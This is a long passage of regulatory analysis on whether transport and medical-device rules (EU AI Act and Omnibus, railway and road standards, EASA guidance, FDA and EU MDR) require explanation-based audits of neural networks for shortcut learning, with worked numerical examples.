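Annex I of the EU AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act applies alongside the laws in Section A, which cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Section B covers railways, motor vehicles and civil aviation, among others. Under Article 2(2), only "Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply" to high-risk AI in Section B products, apart from some rules on supervised test environments. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows the current wording of this exemption.

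Articles 10, 11, 13, 14 and 15 are not on that list, so the maker of a driverless train does not have to comply with them directly. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that many railway applications are high-risk and that explanation methods are therefore necessary for compliance. They are right about the classification, but for a train's safety components it does not trigger the duties in those articles.

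The EU AI Act affects vehicles indirectly, through later rules. Articles 102 to 109 amend the sector laws so that the Act's high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. For railways, these are the technical specifications for interoperability, which set common requirements for trains and tracks across the EU. The amendments have applied since the Omnibus entered into force, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026. The Omnibus's introductory text says that Section B laws will include equivalent requirements "in due course", but sets no deadline for trains, cars or aircraft.

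Lawmakers were stricter about industrial machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B but requires the Commission to add safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. These must ensure that the relevant parts of the AI Act "are reflected", and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of a robot arm therefore has a date to plan for, unlike the maker of a driverless train. The wording for trains, "taken into account", is also weaker than "reflected", since the Commission could consider Article 13 and conclude that a driverless train needs a different rule.

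Even if rail law adopts all the high-risk requirements, a train maker may still lack the access it needs for an audit. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. But Article 25 is not among the requirements that the Commission must take into account for vehicles. A train maker that buys its obstacle detector should therefore write access into the contract. It only needs to run the detector to test edited images, but it also needs the weights to split a detection among the network's channels.

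A government could check whether a train's AI meets Article 13 before any railway rule requires it. The new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in Section B products to assess whether it meets Articles 8 to 15. The state must first adopt a framework for such tests and notify the Commission. The framework could require the developer to list the cues its detector should use and report what happens when testers remove them, though nothing in the Omnibus's introductory text suggests that it must.

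### Systems beside the road and the new dates

Some transport systems fall under the Act directly because Annex III, a separate list of high-risk uses, includes safety components in road traffic management. An example would be a camera system that detects a stopped car in a tunnel and closes the lane. Its provider has to meet Articles 10 to 15 in full.

The Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards become available.

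A tunnel system already on the market before December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament and Council explain that the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. They do not say whether retraining a network on new images counts as a design change. A retrained network may have learned new shortcuts, so it should be audited again either way.

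The Omnibus also clarified that AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it is used only for convenience, efficiency or non-safety aspects of quality control. Software that advises a driver how to save energy will usually be outside the definition. A network that finds defects in photographs of train wheels is harder to classify. Its maker might sell it as a way to reduce maintenance costs, but if the operator has stopped inspecting the wheels in other ways, a missed crack could derail a train.

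### Three ways to accept a risk on the railway

For now, a company that wants to replace a train driver with cameras has to satisfy existing railway law. Regulation (EU) 402/2013 sets out a common safety method for significant changes to the railway. The company identifies the hazards and shows that the risk from each is acceptable, and an independent body assesses its work. The regulation allows three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, and Thomas and Conrad considered how each would work for a perception model.

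| Way to accept the risk | What the company has to show | Difficulty for an obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | It followed recognised rules for the hazard | No generally accepted rules exist for safety-critical machine learning |
| Similar system | The new system is at least as safe as an accepted one | Driverless metros run in a protected environment, and data on human drivers are poor |
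| Explicit risk estimation | The estimated risk meets a stated criterion | The company needs data on how often accidents would happen and how severe they would be |

A company can follow a code of practice, compare risks or estimate risks without showing which cues its detector relies on. A future code of practice could require the company to show these cues, but the other two methods assess risk instead.

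The choice still affects what evidence the company has to collect. Thomas and Conrad discuss the safe.trAIn project's target, a 1% probability of failure on demand, under explicit risk estimation. In an April 2025 keynote on the project, Marc Zeller of Siemens instead presented the target as a comparison with a similar system, aiming to be "overall as good as driver". If the target comes from a comparison, the project has to know how well drivers perform. Thomas and Conrad say that simplistic approaches assume one driver error per 1,000 hours, which would set a demanding standard for the perception system. They also cite research on how few collisions drivers can avoid, which suggests a more lenient standard.

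The word "overall" could also allow a serious fault to pass. Suppose that drivers avoid 30 of every 100 potential collisions with people on the track, and that 70 of the 100 would happen at platforms. The version of the invented detector that raises no false alarms at empty platforms detects the 70 people there but misses the 30 on open track. If the train can stop in time for half the people it detects, it avoids 35 collisions, so it is better than the driver overall.

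An assessor who compared platforms and open track separately would find the fault immediately. The regulation allows this because the company can treat the two as separate hazards. An explanation-based audit can show the company which conditions to separate.

### Railway standards for safety cases and software

EN 50129 sets out the structure of a railway safety case. The case must include reports on quality and safety management, and a technical safety report showing that the system works correctly and stays safe when something fails. The standard doesn't require explanations of a neural network, but the technical safety report is the natural place for them. If the audit showed that the detector works only at platforms, the company could also record that limit as a condition of use.

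EN 50716, the standard for railway software, requires engineers to trace requirements to code. This is the closest it comes to requiring evidence of how a system reaches its outputs, but a neural network cannot meet the requirement in the usual way. The standard mentions AI, but according to Thomas and Conrad it gives no guidance on when developers may use AI or how they should implement and certify it. An assessor therefore has no clause under which to accept an explanation-based audit in place of this tracing.

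The final report on safe.trAIn (2025) from DIN, the German standards institute, confirms that there were still no concrete standards for AI-based perception systems. The project wrote two standards for AI in rail transport.

The project's safety strategy also went further than current railway law requires. Zeller said one aim was to show, as far as possible, that the perception system does "the right things for the right reason". Engineers make each component's inputs and outputs observable in proportion to its influence on safety. They then apply explanation methods where possible and meaningful, and a railway expert checks the behaviour with help from a perception expert. Zeller acknowledged that the project could not explain the whole system end to end.

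One result Zeller presented shows why an assessor would need more than the output of an explanation method. The project used TCAV to test whether the class "obstacle" depended on two concepts, a vehicle on the rails and a person on the rails. Both concepts had the same score, which the project interpreted as a sign that the network was responding to a context they share. That context could be the track itself. Editing the track out of some images would test this, but Zeller did not report such a test.

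### Approval of automated road vehicles

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. The approval authority examines the manufacturer's documentation and safety management system, and tests the vehicle on a track and on the road. The manufacturer must show that any simulation it relies on is credible, and must report safety problems after the vehicle enters service.

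The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a guide to acceptable risk. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this rate would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would need just over eight years to drive that long. Manufacturers therefore have to rely heavily on simulation, and an audit could help them justify that reliance. If the audit finds that a perception model uses different parts of the scene in real and simulated images, the authority has a reason to request more road tests.

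In January 2026, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles agreed on a draft of a worldwide regulation on automated driving systems. The draft follows a similar approach, combining a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests and monitoring in service. A safety case could include evidence about which cues the model uses, but the manufacturer can build its argument without it.

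In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. One of these standards, No. 127, which the road-safety regulator NHTSA adopted in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking and specifies track tests with a pedestrian dummy, in daylight and in darkness. A car passes if it brakes correctly, so the test would not show whether the perception model had responded to a feature that dummies have and people lack. NHTSA also collects reports of crashes involving automated vehicles and can require a recall. An audit would be most useful at that stage, to help establish whether several crashes have the same cause.

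The safety principles under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 require automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government is still preparing the detailed rules for full implementation. The Act does not require a manufacturer to show which cues its software uses, but it provides for inspectors to investigate incidents and learn from them. Their work might resemble the Tempe investigation, where the most informative evidence was a record of the object's label, stored positions and predicted path over time. For that kind of failure, a duty to record data is more useful than a duty to produce heatmaps.

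### Road standards that an audit could support

The voluntary standards for road vehicles deal more directly with the faults that audits find. Under ISO 21448, engineers are expected to look for weaknesses in a function and for the conditions that turn them into dangerous behaviour, even when nothing has broken. If a pedestrian detector relies on zebra crossings, that reliance is the weakness, and a person stepping into the road elsewhere is the condition. Engineers are also expected to reduce the number of dangerous scenarios that nobody has yet identified. An audit can help because each confirmed shortcut suggests scenarios to add to the tests.

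ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors or random hardware faults in AI components, according to Thomas and Conrad. It also gives general guidance on designing a system that stays safe when one of these components is wrong. Explanations can support a safety argument, but a manufacturer may choose other evidence. Automotive SPICE 4.0, which car makers use to assess their suppliers' development processes, has a new group of processes for machine learning, but a supplier can follow them all and still deliver a network that relies on a shortcut.

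### Aviation's explainability objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed approach to explanation in transport. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information "on how an AI/ML application produces its results". It is the only definition in these instruments that clearly concerns the reasons for a model's output.

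Under the guidance, pilots and air traffic controllers need explanations during operation, with a level of detail that suits the time they have, while developers, certification staff and accident investigators need them before or after. The applicant identifies who needs an explanation, specifies what each needs, and documents the methods that will provide it. The applicant also has to record the data that investigators would need to explain the system's behaviour after a flight.

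An audit would mainly serve the people who certify a system. Suppose an aircraft uses a neural network to find the runway in camera images. A pilot on final approach needs to know quickly whether to trust the result, and a heatmap might only be a distraction. The certification team has time to cover the runway numbers in 500 images and check whether the network still finds the runway.

The guidance is not law. In November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which would turn the approach into detailed specifications with accepted ways to meet them. The proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, so it is not a model for a driverless train. The Omnibus also expanded the list of aviation rules for which the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account.

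Thomas and Conrad reported that ED-324, an industry process standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft, had missed its planned publication at the end of 2024. They also describe an alternative to detailed standards, in which the developer argues that a system has three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity means that anything in the system beyond its intended behaviour does no unacceptable harm. A shortcut is one such addition, since nobody specified it, and an audit could provide evidence for or against the claim of innocuity.

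### Guidance for all sectors

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers the use of AI in safety functions of any kind. As a technical report, it gives guidance but sets no requirements. In 2026, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues described it as an interim document pending ISO/IEC TS 22440, a more detailed specification that was still under development.

The report divides AI technology into three classes. In Class I, developers can meet existing safety standards. In Class II, they cannot meet them fully, but they can identify the properties the AI needs and find other ways to achieve them. In Class III, they can do neither. A deep network for obstacle detection could at best be in Class II. The properties the report says developers should consider include transparency, explainability and robustness. It also recommends protective system designs and monitoring during operation, which limit the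 damage when the network is wrong for any reason.

### Should the law require explanations?

Supporters of a duty to explain can cite the COVID-19 detectors. An authority that looked only at how they performed on the developers' own data would have been badly misled. A supplier also has little commercial reason to look for a fault that its customer's acceptance test will not reveal. A legal duty would require the supplier to look for such faults and give the customer a reason to insist on access.

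The argument against such a duty is that it would reward plausible pictures instead of measured safety. Developers can train a network to produce the heatmaps an authority expects, as Batchuluun and colleagues did with lungs. People are also unreliable judges of these pictures. In Müller and Klausing's experiment, hardly anyone rated a network lower when its concept images all had the same background.

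A measurement that Zeller presented shows how easily this could happen. The project computed a heatmap for its track detector, kept only the brightest part, and compared this area $H$ with the true track area $T$:

$$IoU = \frac{|H \cap T|}{|H \cup T|}$$

If the heatmap's bright area has 1,500 pixels, the track has 2,000 and they share 1,000, the score is 1,000/2,500, or 0.4. It isn't clear whether 0.4 is good. A sound detector might score lower because it uses the edge of the gravel beside the track, and a poor one might score well because its heatmap follows the track's sharp edges. Zeller presented the measure as a baseline and a way to start discussion, which is reasonable. If a regulation required a score of at least 0.6, suppliers would train their networks to reach it, whether or not that improved detection.

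A strict duty to use interpretable networks could also exclude the safer system. Suppose that a network nobody can interpret misses 1% of people on the track and an interpretable one misses 2%. Allowing only the interpretable network would lead to ten more missed people in 1,000 encounters. Feifel's results suggest that this trade-off is not inevitable, but a regulator could not assume that it never arises.

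These objections are convincing against a duty that a company could meet by submitting heatmaps, but much weaker against a duty to submit the results of interventions. The company would name the acceptable cues in advance and report how often edits to the images, including control edits, changed the output. An assessor could repeat the test on new images without trusting any explanation method. The test also measures performance under conditions that an ordinary test set leaves out. It would still miss cues that nobody had named and would not produce a failure rate, so it should supplement the existing performance requirements without relaxing them.

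For railways, a duty to audit perception systems with explanation methods could go in the technical specifications for interoperability, since the Commission must already consider the AI Act when it writes rules there on AI safety components. Until such a duty exists, a company can submit an audit voluntarily under most of the existing instruments.

| Instrument | Legal force | What it says on explanation | Possible use of an audit report |
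|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 to 15 and Annex IV | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, but not directly for trains, cars and aircraft | Users must be able to interpret the output | Technical documentation and the search for bias |
| AI Act, Articles 60a and 102 to 109 | In force; they cover real-world tests and future sector rules | The high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" in sector rules | Evidence in a real-world test |
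| Regulation (EU) 402/2013 | Binding for significant changes to EU railways | Nothing | Identifying hazards and conditions to assess separately |
| EN 50129 | Standard; binding where a law or contract refers to it | Nothing specific to AI | Technical safety report and conditions of use |
| EN 50716 | As for EN 50129 | Mentions AI without guidance on its use; requires traceable code | Partial substitute for tracing, if the assessor accepts it |
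| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Binding for approval of fully automated vehicles | No duty to show the model's cues | Support for the credibility of simulation |
| UN draft on automated driving, January 2026 | Binding only in countries that apply it, once in force | No duty to show the model's cues | Part of the safety case |
| US federal safety standards | Binding; manufacturers certify their own vehicles | Nothing | Investigation of crashes and defects |
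| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Britain) | Binding, with detailed rules still to come | No duty to show the model's cues | Authorisation and incident investigation |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Explanations are optional evidence | Finding dangerous scenarios and their causes |
| EASA guidance and Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | Guidance and a proposal | Applicants identify who needs explanations and provide them | Certification and accident investigation |
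| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Guidance | Explainability is a property to consider | Showing how a developer makes up for standards it cannot meet |

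## What medical-device regulators ask for

Software that looks for melanoma in photographs or pneumonia in X-rays is a medical device, and its maker needs permission to sell it, which in the United States comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the EU, an inspection organisation called a notified body certifies most such software. Both mainly examine how often the software is right, for which patients, and whether doctors can use it safely. Neither has to ask which cues the network relies on, even though the FDA's draft guidance describes shortcuts in some detail.

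### Routes to the American market

Most makers of image-reading software use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. If no comparable device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can file a De Novo request to create a new category of device. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must prove that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison.

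The FDA can accept a neural network as equivalent to a product that contains no AI. According to its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the two products need the same intended use, and the AI must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The draft includes a fictional application for a network that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X". The network detects 87% of patients with the disease and correctly rules it out in 83% of the others, compared with 82% and 81% for the older product. These figures would look the same if the network had learned to recognise the recording machine used at a hospital with many sick patients.

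The FDA rejected a petition to exempt some radiology detection software from the 510(k) review requirement, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter for regulatory specialists.

### An exemption that images cannot use

American law tests whether a doctor can follow the software's reasons, but passing that test is not enough to exempt software that reads images. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinical decision is not a device if it meets four criteria, and Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) stresses that it must meet all of them. One criterion, as summarized in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations. Another, described in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*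 (2026), excludes any software intended to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image".

A program that classifies a photograph of a mole is therefore a device, even if it comes with a good explanation of its output. Another program might take a dermatologist's written findings, such as an irregular border and three colours, and list the guideline that applies to each. That program might not need FDA review, because the dermatologist can check the guideline against the patient.

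On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). The new version relaxed several points, including by removing the discussion of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. But Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute expects little effect on traditional radiology AI, because anything that analyses images directly still counts as a device (quoted in Carey, *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*).

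For software outside that group, the FDA still considers whether the healthcare professional can understand the basis of a recommendation, according to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026). A professional's ability to follow the stated reasons is weak evidence about how the software works. A language model could list sensible reasons for a recommendation it reached in some other way, much as one of the driving models wrote accurate sentences that hardly affected its path.

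### A draft that describes shortcuts

The FDA issued its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices on 7 January 2025 and has not yet finalised it. In July 2026, the FDA's website still marked it "Not for implementation". It was only on the agency's second-priority list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which starts in October 2026.

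Even the final version will only contain recommendations. It may also change. Mondaq reports that in January 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, previewed both a new risk-based framework for AI and plans to drop at least half of the agency's digital health guidance. That month the agency also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

The draft is still worth reading closely because the FDA based it on its experience reviewing such devices. The FDA warns that a network can learn features of a particular scanner or clinic that have little to do with the patient's condition. It gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler, and adds that the error is especially hard to find if the test images contain the same confounder. DeGrave and colleagues had already shown this problem in COVID-19 detectors.

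The FDA asks device makers for better test data. It says test images should generally come from clinics that supplied no training images, and that three or more geographically diverse U.S. sites may be appropriate. Makers should also report results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment.

These checks catch many shortcuts, but an invented case shows how one could pass. A melanoma classifier relies only on whether the image contains a ruler. At each of three new clinics, doctors put a ruler beside 80% of melanomas and 20% of other lesions, regardless of the patient's age or sex. Altogether, the test includes 100 melanomas and 900 other lesions.

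| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Other lesions correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 80% |
| Any one clinic | 80% | 80% |
| Women only, or men only | 80% | 80% |
| With a ruler | 100% | 0% |
| Without a ruler | 0% | 100% |

The FDA recommends judging a result by its 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 71% to 87% for the melanomas, so the classifier would meet a target of 70%. The fault is visible only in the last two rows. A maker could include these rows because the FDA's list of subgroups ends with "other relevant confounding factors", but someone would first have to think of rulers, and an explanation method could give them the idea.

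Quality filters can hide the problem further. The FDA describes two hypothetical phone apps for skin disease that share a diagnostic model, one of which rejects more photographs as "low quality". That app may appear more accurate only because it has discarded the difficult cases. Suppose it rejects 20 of 100 melanomas and detects 76 of the remaining 80, a detection rate of 95%. The FDA suggests also calculating the worst case, in which the model would have failed on every rejected image. The detection rate would then be 76%. If the filter rejected photographs without a ruler, the test would also lose the images most likely to expose the shortcut.

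### Information for users and evidence about the model

Much of the transparency regulators ask for concerns what the maker tells people. In 2024 the FDA, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator published joint principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning. The information to be communicated includes the device's intended use, development and performance, along with its logic "when available". A maker that does not know its network's logic can therefore follow the principles by describing everything else.

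The FDA's draft takes the same approach. A maker should tell users where the training data came from, how the device performed and what its known limitations are. If the screen can show heatmaps, the maker should describe them and explain what they add to the output. The FDA acknowledges that it may not be feasible to explain a deep network well enough for a user to completely understand the basis of its recommendations.

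The FDA warns that poorly designed explanation tools, or ones not validated with their intended users, "could also significantly mislead users". Makers should therefore test them, but the draft doesn't specify which test is appropriate. A usability study can show that radiologists know what the colours on a heatmap mean, but the maker would need a separate test to show that the heatmap is faithful to the network.

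For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which doctors read cases both with and without the device. This measures the benefit of the whole product, including any heatmap. To isolate the heatmap's effect, the maker could add a condition in which doctors see the network's prediction without the heatmap. The heatmap might add nothing, since Müller's review found that heatmaps rarely helped people who already had the network's prediction.

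### Where an audit would fit in an American application

No part of the application requires an explanation-based audit, but several parts could include one. The middle column of the table summarises the FDA's recommendations, and the last column lists the evidence an auditor could supply.

| Part of the application | What the maker should include | Audit evidence that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Sources, sites, equipment and limitations of the data | How often each suspected cue appears with and without the disease |
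| Model description | Enough detail for a specialist to build an equivalent model | Concepts found in the trained network |
| Performance testing | Planned tests, subgroups and robustness to foreseeable changes | Outputs for edited images and control edits |
| Risk management file | Risks and the measures that control them | Confirmed shortcuts and the results of repairs |
| Labelling | Known limitations | Conditions in which a cue no longer works |

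The model description mostly covers how the network was built, including its architecture and training, and gives little evidence about how it reasons. A specialist who followed the description could build a network of the same design that relied on different cues, so an auditor has to examine the trained version that the maker will sell.

Tests with edited images fit better in performance testing. The FDA notes that an image classifier may be sensitive to shifts, rotation, noise and changes in light, particularly on a phone. An auditor who removes a ruler or shifts the colour of the skin is testing the same kind of sensitivity, and some clinics photograph moles without rulers. The maker should choose the edits and the pass mark in advance, since the FDA warns against adjusting a model in light of its test results. It should also use separate images to search for shortcuts during development,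 because otherwise it could adjust the network to suit the images meant to provide an independent check.

The same evidence matters after approval. A maker can describe future modifications in a predetermined change control plan and, once the FDA has authorised the plan, carry them out without a new application. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. If a plan allows retraining, it could require the maker to repeat the edits each time.

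The FDA is considering an assessment for devices built on generative AI that is modelled on the training of doctors. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper of 18 August 2026 that proposes benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use but sets no policy. The comparison with doctors is limited because a model may base its answer on an irrelevant cue, such as the hospital's name on an X-ray, while an examiner can reasonably assume that a medical student does not.

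### What outsiders can learn

An outside researcher usually sees only the public summary of an authorised device. The FDA recommends that summaries cover the type of model, the training and test data, the patients' demographics, the statistical confidence of the predictions and plans for updates. It also suggests an optional "model card", a short standard description that would include known biases or failure modes. Neither list includes explanation methods. Makers can also leave out trade secrets.

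Existing summaries often omit more basic facts. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* and found a clinical performance study reported for 505 of them (55.9%), while 218 summaries (24.1%) stated that the maker had conducted none. Of the 505, only 145 (28.7%) gave data by sex and 117 (23.2%) addressed age groups. FDA reviewers may have seen results that the summaries omit, so these figures cover only what the public can check and may understate how much testing makers did.

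A hospital that wants to know whether a product relies on markers or rulers will therefore rarely find the answer in a summary and would have to run its own tests.

### European certification

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation (EU) 2017/745, a notified body checks the maker's quality system and technical documentation. No central EU agency approves devices. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is at least in risk class IIa, and every class from IIa up requires a notified body. The software moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

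The regulation requires enough clinical evidence to show that the device is safe and performs as intended. Official guidance on software, MDCG 2020-1, divides this evidence into three parts:

- a valid association between the software's output and the patient's condition
- technical performance, meaning that the software produces its output accurately and reliably
- clinical performance, meaning that the output is clinically relevant when doctors use the software as intended

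An audit could strengthen the evidence for a valid association by showing that a classifier relies on a feature dermatologists accept as a sign of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil, rather than on a ruler in the image. But the guidance concerns the link between the output and the disease, so a maker could argue that accurate results on real patients are enough. The ruler classifier's output is also associated with melanoma, as long as doctors keep using rulers in the same way.

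The AI Act adds further duties. Its high-risk requirements apply directly to medical devices, but not to trains or cars. MDCG 2025-6, the official June 2025 guidance on how the two laws fit together, explains that an AI device is high-risk if a notified body must assess it. The maker can combine the documentation for both laws in one file. Certification of most image-reading software will therefore include the search for biased data and the requirement for interpretable output.

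The 2026 Omnibus left medical devices in that group but postponed these duties to 2 August 2028. The duties may never apply in this form, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate revision of the medical-device rules that would move devices into the same group as trains and cars. The high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only through later medical-device legislation.

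### Should approval depend on an explanation?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued against making explainability a requirement. They were mainly concerned with a doctor who has to interpret one explanation for one patient. A heatmap may highlight part of a chest X-ray that contains both a cloudy patch of lung and the edge of the heart. The doctor cannot tell which of them the network used, and is likely to assume it was the one she would have used. They recommended thorough validation instead, both inside and outside the hospitals that supplied the data.

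Medicine has a precedent for this position. Doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee drew what looks like the opposite conclusion from their COVID-19 audit, calling explainable AI a prerequisite for using such models in clinics, because a network can rely on the same shortcut at a new hospital and still score well there. Drug trials have some protection against this problem because they assign the drug at random, so other differences between patients tend to even out. X-ray collections lack this protection, so the sickest patients may be the ones whose images have a particular marker.

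The two sides are partly talking about different users. Suppose a heatmap highlights the ruler in 30% of photographs if the network relies on rulers, and in 10% if it does not. A doctor who thinks there is a 10% chance that the network relies on rulers should raise that to only 25% after seeing one highlighted ruler. A tester with 500 photographs would expect about 150 highlighted rulers in the first case and 50 in the second, so the tester could easily tell the cases apart, and could then remove the rulers to check. An explanation that is too unreliable to reassure a doctor about one patient can therefore still give a tester a good reason to investigate. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept part of this, since they see a use for explanations in developing and auditing models.

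The tester's advantage depends on knowing the 10% figure. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps often highlight a tag that the network ignores, so a tester without a clean network for comparison could misread 150 heatmaps with bright rulers as well.

Researchers still disagree about whether good validation is enough without a search for shortcuts. Ghassemi and her co-authors are right that a test at several hospitals measures how often the device is wrong, which is what patients need to know. Their argument is less convincing for shortcuts that work at all of those hospitals. Testing only at clinics that use rulers, for example, would not reveal that the ruler classifier fails without them.

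As with trains, requiring makers to report test results on edited images could address this without making them explain their networks. The maker would first list the cues that commonly accompany the disease in its training images, such as rulers, markers and tubes. It could compile the list from heatmaps, from counterfactual images or by asking the clinic's photographer. Any of these methods would probably have been enough to identify rulers as a cue for the ruler classifier.
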